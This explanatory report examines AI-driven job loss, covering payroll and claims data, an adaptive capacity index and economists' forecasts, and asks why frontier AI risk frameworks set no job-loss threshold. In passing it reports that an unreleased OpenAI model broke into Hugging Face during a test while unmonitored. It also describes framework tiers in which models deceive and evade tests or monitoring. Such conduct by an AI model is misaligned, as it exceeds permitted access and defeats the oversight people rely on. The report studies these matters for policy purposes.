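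Each existing source provides part of what such a survey would. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll dashboard shows monthly employment by age and AI exposure, but not whether a firm uses AI. Revelio tracks adoption, and in September it reported that the number of firms starting to use AI each month had fallen 17 percent since July. Job postings show a fall in demand for workers before employment falls, but firms sometimes advertise jobs they never fill.

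Pay is harder to interpret. Business Today reports that, according to the job site Indeed, advertised pay for AI-exposed jobs has risen 5.7 percent relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release. The estimate fell to 4.7 percent when Indeed compared each job title with its own past pay, and to 2.4 percent once it accounted for seniority. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from a shift towards senior jobs. Advertised pay also covers only jobs employers still want to fill, so it could keep rising in an occupation that has stopped hiring beginners.

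Forecasters could estimate when clients would have a reason to switch to AI by tracking both its success rate and its cost per attempt, but not from either number alone. At its full budget of $150 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 would still cost more per acceptable project than the average fee of $633 in the freelance work that Mazeika and colleagues collected. On these figures, AI would become cheaper once it succeeded on about 24 percent of projects, or once an attempt cost $100 at July's success rate. Checking the work would raise the cost, and AI is probably already cheaper for some kinds of project.

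### Who could cope with losing a job

Even an accurate count of lost jobs would be a poor guide to the harm, because losing a job costs some workers far more than others. The expected harm in an occupation is roughly

chance of displacement × number of workers displaced × average loss per worker

Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, helps with the last of these. It covers 356 occupations and combines four characteristics:

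- workers' typical savings after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles
- how well their skills would transfer to other occupations
- how densely packed with jobs the places where they work are
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

For skills, they compare an occupation *i* with every other occupation *j*:

T_i = Σ_j E_j × s_ij × (1 + g_j) / Σ_j E_j × (1 + g_j)

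Here E is the number of jobs in the other occupation, s the similarity of its skills, and g its projected growth over ten years. Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations of equal size. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is projected to shrink by 20 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and is projected to grow by 20 percent. The clerk's score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2) / 2, or 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 she would get if growth were left out.

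Manning and Aguirre put the four characteristics on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the results. A score of 22 means that an occupation's average worker is better placed than 22 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants, general | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks, general | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
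| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |

Office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure but are near opposite ends of the adaptive capacity scale. Across all occupations, exposure and adaptive capacity rise together (a correlation of 0.5), mainly because people in exposed jobs tend to have more savings. College towns and state capitals have the largest shares of workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, because universities and state governments employ many clerks. The share in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, is 2.9 percent, below the average of 3.9 percent across metropolitan areas.

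Manning and Aguirre write that neither the index nor an exposure score can predict how likely displacement is, and that a strong measure of that risk "remains elusive". The index describes the average worker in an occupation, so it doesn't show when a particular analyst has large debts.

The index's treatment of age fits poorly with the employment data. A high share of older workers lowers an occupation's score, and there is good evidence for this. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. But in the payroll records, people in their early twenties are the ones who have lost ground. Many of them were never hired, whereas the index assesses how well workers would cope with losing a job. Manning and Aguirre do mention research showing that people who graduate in a recession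 can earn less for years, and they tried versions of the index that count the share of workers under 25.

Moving to an occupation that needs similar skills doesn't guarantee a good outcome, either. In UCLA Newsroom's *Job loss and AI-exposed jobs*, the sociologist Jennie Brand describes a "mobility trap" in which people who leave a declining occupation often end up in another declining one. She considers workers most at risk when their occupation is both highly exposed to AI and expected to shrink. Fewer than 1 percent of the payroll and bookkeeping clerks in her team's LinkedIn data list a generative AI skill, although clerks may be less likely than engineers to keep a detailed profile.

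### What forecasters expect for jobs

Researchers can also ask people for their probabilities instead of deriving a forecast from task data. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of this kind that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public.

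The researchers asked economists about the economy in general and then under different assumptions about AI. As Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports, "moderate" progress by 2030 meant systems that could run partly autonomous research labs and complete complex projects under supervision. "Rapid" progress meant systems that could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. On average, the economists gave moderate progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress 14 percent, leaving 39 percent for slower progress.

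The main question about jobs was on labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was roughly 61.9 percent at the time. The median respondent in every group expected a small decline that an ageing population could explain. If progress was rapid, the economists expected participation to fall to 59.3 percent by 2030.

Part of that drop would happen even without rapid AI progress. Futurism reports the economists' general forecast as a fall of "1.6 percent", which could mean 1.6 percentage points or 1.6 percent of the current rate. Depending on which it means, rapid progress would lower participation by an extra 1.0 to 1.6 points, or roughly 3 to 4 million people in an adult population of about 275 million.

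The same economists expected unemployment to change little. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, their median forecast for 2030 was 5 to 6 percent in every scenario, because many people who lost work would retire early or stop looking. Official statistics don't count such people as unemployed, so if the economists are right, a warning system based on the unemployment rate could miss much of the harm.

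Like an exposure score, the survey doesn't estimate how much an individual occupation will grow or shrink. HCAMag points out that it only ranks occupations by how likely experts were to place them above or below zero growth. A government could learn which jobs economists expect to shrink, but not whether the loss would be 2 percent or 40 percent.

The economists also disagreed more about what AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* explains that two economists could both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and still expect very different effects on participation. Better benchmarks might therefore settle only the smaller part of the disagreement. The economists' answers are several months old, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from about 4 to nearly 16 percent,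 so some of them might now give rapid progress a higher chance.

### Official monitoring

The US government collects much of the data a forecast would need, but not in one place. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that employers send wage records to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau links them to show who works where. The records arrive four to six months late and don't include occupation, so they can't show whether a firm lost clerks or engineers. Employers must also give notice of many large layoffs, but those notices don't go to the federal government.

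Data on claims for unemployment benefits arrive much faster but are incomplete. In some years, most unemployed Americans didn't apply. Equitable Growth notes that some people don't know they qualify, and that some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down.

California now uses these claims to watch for the effects of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered better tracking of the workforce in May 2026, and CBS News' *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* describes the dashboard that followed. Every month, the state groups new claims by how exposed the person's last job was to AI. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*, from the state agency that pays the benefits, also breaks them down by age, education, industry and region. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), by university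 researchers who helped build the tracker, calls exposure an "indirect proxy for actual AI use".

The first results showed no statewide rise in unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among graduates in those occupations, according to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*. People with master's degrees and doctorates made about 13,000 claims in November 2022 and have made between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023. AI could be part of the reason, but the increase had appeared by mid-2023, when few firms had used language models for long and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

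The tracker's figures also depend on how exposure is measured. The August edition of California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counts about 52,200 monthly claims from highly exposed occupations if exposure means what AI could do, and 71,800 if it means observed use. The second figure then fell by 9 percent in a single update, to 65,300. Californians' use of AI probably didn't fall that quickly, so the drop likely has another cause.

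A more serious limitation is that people generally need recent earnings to claim unemployment benefits, so a graduate who can't find a first job won't appear in California's tracker. In the payroll data, the gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring. The tracker could therefore miss the kind of job loss that has the most evidence so far.

The United Kingdom can notice a fall in youth employment sooner, because employers report to the tax authority whenever they pay their staff. The Office for National Statistics publishes monthly counts of employees by age, industry and region from these reports. But the reports don't include occupation, so officials could see that fewer people in their early twenties had jobs in finance without knowing whether the missing jobs were ones that AI can do.

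## Which harms have thresholds in frontier risk frameworks, and why is job loss not among them?

Leading AI developers set capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control, but none appears to have set one for job loss. This is partly because of the laws they have to follow, but more because of how they define severe harm. OpenAI has published criteria detailed enough to check whether job loss would meet them.

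### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most serious risks, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

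OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI sets tiers of increasing model ability for all of them except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

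Other large developers have similar lists. They revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Framework | Harms or abilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, models that resist control |
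| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |

Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" comes closest to measuring labour, because it refers to a model's ability to do expert-level tasks by itself. But Microsoft tracks it as a risk to national security and public safety, not to the experts' jobs.

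Chinese developers don't seem to set thresholds for job loss either. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, lists disruption to employment among AI's social risks, but it is official guidance, not a developer's policy, and it doesn't tie the risk to a test of any model.

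### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's list may change, because the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, saying the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made the decision because it had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, and because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

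OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. It was still using the existing framework in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described unfinished work on a further framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, about the risks of continuing to train a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use and another before public release. All this work concerns models that behave dangerously or escape control, so there is little reason to expect the replacement to add a category for jobs.

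OpenAI went further on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The first safety test would be monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

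The proposal doesn't mention jobs, although its aim of keeping people in control of the future might seem to include them. A limit on superintelligence wouldn't protect jobs indirectly, because a model could do most office work as well as the people now paid to do it and still be far below the limit.

### How the law shapes the list

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that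 amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

Job loss doesn't fit this definition. Suppose a company replaces 12,000 workers who earn $90,000 each with an AI system, and they lose $1.08 billion in pay over the following year. The layoff might count as a single incident, but lost wages aren't damaged property, and replacing staff isn't one of the listed acts. Losses across a whole economy wouldn't come from a single incident either, because they would result from decisions by thousands of employers.

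OpenAI uses nearly the same test in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under the Californian law. The $1 billion figure is far lower than the one in its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Job loss could fit the *Preparedness Framework* definition more easily in one way, because "economic damage" is broader than damage to property and OpenAI doesn't limit it to a single incident.

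The EU's AI Act leaves more room for harms such as job loss, because it defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes the same four. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still requires it to assess systemic risks.

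The Code also has developers look for systemic risks beyond those four. A template for such frameworks by METR, a testing nonprofit, lists economic security among the wider concerns. The term is vague and could refer to supply chains or financial stability as easily as to employment. But if a developer judged mass unemployment to be a systemic risk of its model, it could include that risk in its framework, and the Code would then require it to decide how much of the risk was acceptable.

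So far OpenAI has kept to the four. The law explains why manipulation is in one of OpenAI's frameworks and not the other, but not why job loss is in neither, because California and the EU set only minimum requirements. OpenAI says it uses the *Preparedness Framework* where its own practices go beyond the law.

### Job loss against OpenAI's five criteria

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework.

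| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does job loss meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Not with today's tests |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Possibly, depending on what counts as damage |
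| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 couldn't produce at that scale or cost | Yes, if losses are fast and widespread |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can prevent or repair | No, unless it happens very fast |

Job loss easily meets the plausibility requirement. An employer with a model that does clerical work could hire fewer clerks, and the payroll data on young workers suggest that some employers may already be doing so.

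Job loss can also be net new, even though machines have displaced workers for centuries. Cyberattacks and biological weapons existed before 2021, but OpenAI counts them as net new because AI could make them possible on a larger scale, at lower cost or for people who couldn't manage them before. By the same reasoning, the replacement of analysts, clerks and programmers across many industries within a few years would qualify, but a further slow decline in bank tellers wouldn't.

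#### Measurability

OpenAI asks for tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Its biological tests measure how much useful information a model can give at each of the five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. If a model gives a novice enough help, one determined group could cause the harm.

Job loss requires decisions by thousands of employers, and AI with the same benchmark score can increase jobs in one industry and reduce them in another. Today's benchmarks therefore measure the potential for automation fairly well, but not the potential for severe harm to workers.

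The biological tests also deserve some scepticism. OpenAI calls its routine tests proxies, and there is no record of AI-assisted attacks on this scale to compare them with. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If it were equally cautious about jobs, it would probably have to treat today's best models as having crossed almost any threshold it chose. Such a threshold couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so job loss still does worse on this criterion, even though there are more data on it.

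#### Severity

Workers in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year. If their total pay fell by 10 percent, they would lose $300 billion a year, which is within OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". OpenAI doesn't give a period over which to count the damage, so a fall of 1 percent that lasted ten years would also reach $300 billion.

However, much of that money would go to other people instead of disappearing. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs $10,000 a year and produces the same work. The clerk loses $60,000, while the firm's owners or customers gain $50,000. While she is out of work, the direct loss to the economy is at most the $10,000 spent on the AI system. Once she finds other work worth more than that, the economy is better off, though she may still be worse off. If the same proportions applied to the $300 billion,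 the net loss would be about $50 billion, well below OpenAI's threshold.

Whether job loss is severe enough therefore depends on whose losses count as "economic damage", which OpenAI doesn't define. The term can't mean only net losses, because a cyberattack that stole $300 billion would also be a transfer, and no developer would dismiss it for that reason. Unlike theft, an employer's purchase of a cheaper service is legal and usually benefits customers. That may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't determine the size of the harm.

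Job loss is also associated with higher death rates. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50 to 100 percent in the year after they lost their jobs. If a million workers with a normal annual death rate of 0.4 percent suffered the smaller of these increases, about 2,000 more of them would die that year. The men in the study had lost stable jobs in a region with few alternatives, so this estimate is probably too high for most people whose work AI might replace. Still, mass displacement could come close to OpenAI's threshold for deaths as well as its threshold for economic damage.

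Any losses so far are smaller. In the ADP payroll data, the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations comes to roughly 1 percent of all employment. Among the country's roughly 160 million workers, that would be 1.6 million jobs. At $50,000 each, the missing pay would be $80 billion a year, before subtracting what these people earn in other jobs. This estimate is high, because the government survey found a much smaller gap and AI may have caused only part of it. However, OpenAI's criterion concerns what a capability could plausibly lead to, not what it has already done.

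#### Speed and repair

Job loss fails the last criterion most clearly. OpenAI requires that the harm be felt at once, or be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. The gap among young workers has built up over more than three years, and governments can help people who lose their jobs through unemployment benefits, retraining and wage subsidies. These measures are feasible even if governments don't use them well or soon enough.

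Job loss does lasting harm to some workers. A clerk who never works again can't get those years back, but money can replace some of what she has lost, which isn't true for the victims of an epidemic.

A very fast disruption might meet the criterion. If most firms reorganised around AI in the same year, unemployment offices could receive more claims than they could process, and retraining would help little if AI could also do the new jobs. The harm would then be close to immediate. The criterion therefore excludes the job loss economists have observed so far, but not the kind Dario Amodei has warned about.

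OpenAI also seems to apply the criterion flexibly. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could be hard to follow and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Those consequences would be indirect, and the acceleration could take months. OpenAI calls this risk "potentially irremediable", and someone who expects very fast progress in AI could say the same of mass unemployment. The EU's Code is less strict, since it counts high speed and difficulty of reversal towards a risk being systemic but requires neither.

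### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used to cover one harm that spreads gradually through society, but OpenAI has since removed it. The first version, from December 2023, had a category for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for this and rated its text abilities "medium" risk, which still allowed release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company would deal with persuasion outside the framework. In the framework itself, OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would rely on its written rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of people who used them for influence operations. It also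 pointed to its work on labelling AI-generated content and its support for state laws on the subject.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue ahead of the effects on society. His objection has some force. Under the new measures, OpenAI can enforce its ban on political campaigning only after it notices a violation, whereas a threshold would have applied before release.

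OpenAI's answer is also reasonable, at least for elections. A test can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but their effect on a vote depends on who receives them, who else is campaigning and whether social media companies remove them. A developer can observe little of this before release. It can also observe little of a model's effect on jobs, which depends on employers, customers and the law.

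About a year later, persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had to include it because the EU's Code names manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. OpenAI hadn't changed its mind about testing, and it repeats in the framework that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with such risks. Legislators could presumably get job loss onto the list in the same way, but the manipulation entry also has no level at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

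### Thresholds that already refer to workers

AI research is the only job for which developers have set thresholds for AI that can do people's work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024.

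OpenAI gives two alternative tests for its Critical threshold, which it calls a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is developing a new generation of models in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

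Other developers have used similar definitions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost as the team. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. An economist could apply these definitions to accountants by changing the job title. Google DeepMind's definition also includes the cost comparison an employer would make, which most benchmarks leave out.

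OpenAI's High threshold describes augmentation, in which each researcher gets an assistant, while Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds describe automation. All three companies are worried that AI research could speed up so much that people could no longer find and control new dangers in time, and are not trying to protect researchers' jobs.

The tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's 2026 framework also compare models with people:

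| Tier | Ability compared with people | Ability to avoid control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but less well than experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably avoids detection by many kinds of test |
| 3 | Better than the most expert people on most complex projects, working alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

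Evidence for the middle column would also be evidence about job displacement. One of OpenAI's examples for tier 2 is a model that can reliably complete large software projects from start to finish, which would interest anyone forecasting demand for programmers. But each tier's description also includes the ability to avoid control, so a model that did expert work and never hid anything might not reach tier 2, though employers would probably prefer it. OpenAI also says that these tiers are exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

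A developer can set a threshold more easily for AI researchers than for accountants because it employs the researchers. It can see which of their tasks the model takes over and how much faster the work goes, and it decides whether to hire fewer people. Anthropic's study of its own staff, for instance, could link the use of AI agents to hiring. A developer can also test the model on accountants' tasks, but it has little information about what happens in the firms that buy the model.

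These thresholds would be a poor warning of job loss in general. AI research is among the hardest computer work people do, so a model might take over much clerical work years before it could replace a research scientist. But AI is already particularly good at programming, so the order could be different in some occupations.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives a specific reason for leaving out job loss. The closest is OpenAI's general explanation that it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because society needs to solve that problem. That reason would also apply to job loss, but OpenAI hasn't said so in either document.

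Critics often suspect commercial interest, as Etzioni did over persuasion. The argument is stronger for job loss. Very few customers want help with a biological weapon, so a developer loses almost no revenue by refusing them, but many businesses buy AI to get more work done with fewer people. A threshold for job loss would restrict the model just as it became most valuable to those businesses.

Commercial interest may well make developers reluctant to limit the sale of AI for office work, but it can't fully explain why job loss has no threshold, because developers have accepted expensive limits elsewhere. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power it needs for its most capable training runs, and that the company paused some training for about two weeks. OpenAI also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety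 standards.

The design of the frameworks may matter more. OpenAI lists three main ways to stop malicious users: the model can refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI can monitor use and block people who cause harm, or OpenAI can limit access to people it trusts. All three assume that harmful requests differ from ordinary ones. But a request to build a financial model looks the same whether the analyst who sends it will keep her job or lose it. OpenAI writes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing a model's capability. Reducing the risk of job loss probably would, because the harm comes from the model doing what customers paid for.

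Competition would also make a job-loss threshold difficult to maintain. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk won't rise much, and remain more protective than the other developer. Several companies already sell capable AI for office work, so if a job-loss threshold had the same clause, OpenAI might be free to relax it from the start. A single company that held back its model would also save few jobs, because employers could buy a competitor's.

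Job loss may lack a threshold as much because of who wrote the first frameworks as because of any decision about jobs. OpenAI traces its approach partly to METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which a developer must have stronger protections in place before it builds more dangerous models. The people who developed this idea were worried mainly about catastrophes, and economists who study employment had little part in it.

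None of these reasons explains why job loss isn't one of OpenAI's research categories. These categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously. OpenAI commits to studying how the harm might happen, improving the tests and publishing summaries where it can. Adding job loss wouldn't require it to limit sales. Job loss seems to fit the description quite well, and OpenAI already does some of this work outside the framework with GDPval. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI regards job loss as a different kind of problem, to be handled by other people with other tools.

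### What developers do about jobs instead

On job loss, developers mostly collect and publish data. OpenAI has a benchmark and studies of business use, and Anthropic has its Economic Index and a measure called observed exposure. These give governments and researchers data they wouldn't otherwise have, but neither company has set a threshold at which it would change what it sells.

OpenAI's leaders have also said they don't want AI to take over all work. In TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Pachocki say the aim is to help people make better decisions. The same June 2026 note lists an automated AI researcher and a faster-growing economy among OpenAI's main goals. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely as possible" and to prevent a few companies, governments or individuals from gaining too much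 power. These are statements of purpose, and it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken them.

OpenAI's most specific proposals on jobs are for governments. Its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the gains from AI. It also proposed extra unemployment benefits and other support that would start automatically when measures of displacement passed preset levels, and end when conditions improved. OpenAI therefore supports thresholds for job loss, but crossing one would require the government to pay benefits while OpenAI could keep selling the model.

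## Should economic disruption be a capability threshold?

No large AI developer appears to have proposed a capability threshold for job loss, but some AI policy researchers have. A system crosses their threshold if it can displace a substantial number of jobs in a society without adequate protection, such as a basic income, leaving large groups unable to support themselves. This threshold depends on a country's safety net as well as on the model, so the same model might cross it in the United States but not in Denmark.

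More people support preparing for job loss in general. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that over 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, signed an open letter in July. They asked policymakers to prioritise research and build guardrails before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Their request leaves open whether the guardrails should apply to AI developers, employers or governments.

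### The case for a threshold

Job loss could be as damaging as some of the harms that developers already test for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI progress partly because a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might soon take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mass displacement could cost workers a similar sum, even if firms and customers gained much of what the workers lost.

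Developers also learn what a model can do before anyone else, because they test it before release and use it in their own work. They may know months before a labour ministry that it can do most of a claims processor's tasks. But governments hold kinds of employment data that Amodei says his company can't see, as he points out in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Fast displacement may be hard to reverse. Amodei worries that the economy could get stuck with extreme growth and extreme inequality. A more ordinary problem, a shortage of experienced workers, could arise much sooner. If firms stop hiring beginners for five years, they will later be short of people with five years' experience, and they won't be able to recruit them from competitors that did the same.

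Finally, a threshold would force people to prepare. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, which is about as long as AI took to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at large AI companies. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal how disruptive AI will be. If a government waited to find out before drafting a law, many people would probably have lost their jobs by the time the law passed.

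### The harm and the product are the same ability

A developer can't remove a model's ability to do bookkeeping and still sell it for bookkeeping. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts".

The best reply is that developers can choose what kind of product to build around a model. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, by Acemoglu and two other economists, defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that helps an electrician find faults in unfamiliar equipment might let her take on harder jobs, while an agent that answers customers' calls does work that a person used to do. Amodei says Anthropic looks for ways to keep people active when they work with AI and encourages customers to do more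 with their existing staff.

But the customer makes the final decision, because an employer with access to the model can build the fully automatic version itself, or use a tool meant to help its staff and then employ fewer of them. The objection therefore defeats any threshold that relies on technical safeguards, but not one that requires a report to the government or a payment to workers.

### A rival would do the work instead

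If a developer's nearest rival is four months behind, holding back a model delays the job losses by four months at most and costs the developer four months of sales.

A law could bind every company that sells AI in the country, wherever it builds its models. Amodei accepts this reasoning for safety, since he wants governments to make other developers match Anthropic's commitments. Job loss is easier to regulate in one respect, because employers who use AI are easier for a government to find than terrorists who use it.

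However, employers also have foreign competitors, so a country that kept AI out of its call centres might lose the calls to a centre abroad that used it. The objection about competition is close to fatal for a voluntary stop by one company and still serious for a national one. It matters much less for disclosure, because a developer can publish its test results and keep selling the model.

### Who should weigh the gains against the losses?

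When an insurer automates its claims department, customers may pay less while clerks lose their jobs. One country might let this happen and compensate the clerks, while another might slow it down. An AI company has no mandate to make that choice, and it profits if the automation goes ahead.

Amodei doesn't want governments to make the choice by blocking models either. His June essay proposes a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would assess the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He writes that this power "must be scoped" to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism. He doesn't explain why jobs are missing from the list, but the comparison with aviation suggests a reason.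 An aviation regulator checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly, not how it will affect jobs in other industries. A government that could block a model to save jobs might also use that power to protect the industries that lobbied it most effectively.

Those who favour a threshold can reply that releasing a model is also a choice, and at present the developer makes it alone. Elected governments can't weigh gains and losses they don't know are coming. A threshold could require the developer to inform the government and leave the decision to it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to let developers decide how much job loss is acceptable, but it supports informing legislators earlier. Legislators would have some reason to use the information, since about three quarters of American adults fear that AI will eliminate jobs, according to an average of polls in Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above*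 (2026).

### A threshold that goes off at the wrong time

With today's measures, most alarms about particular occupations could be false, and a threshold would turn each false alarm into an obligation to act. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly state how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might say that AI must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

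A risk threshold for jobs might require that a new model add no more than 10 percentage points to the chance that employment in any large occupation falls by a fifth within two years. The next step would be to find the benchmark score that corresponds to this risk, but nobody knows how, because the same score has different effects in different industries.

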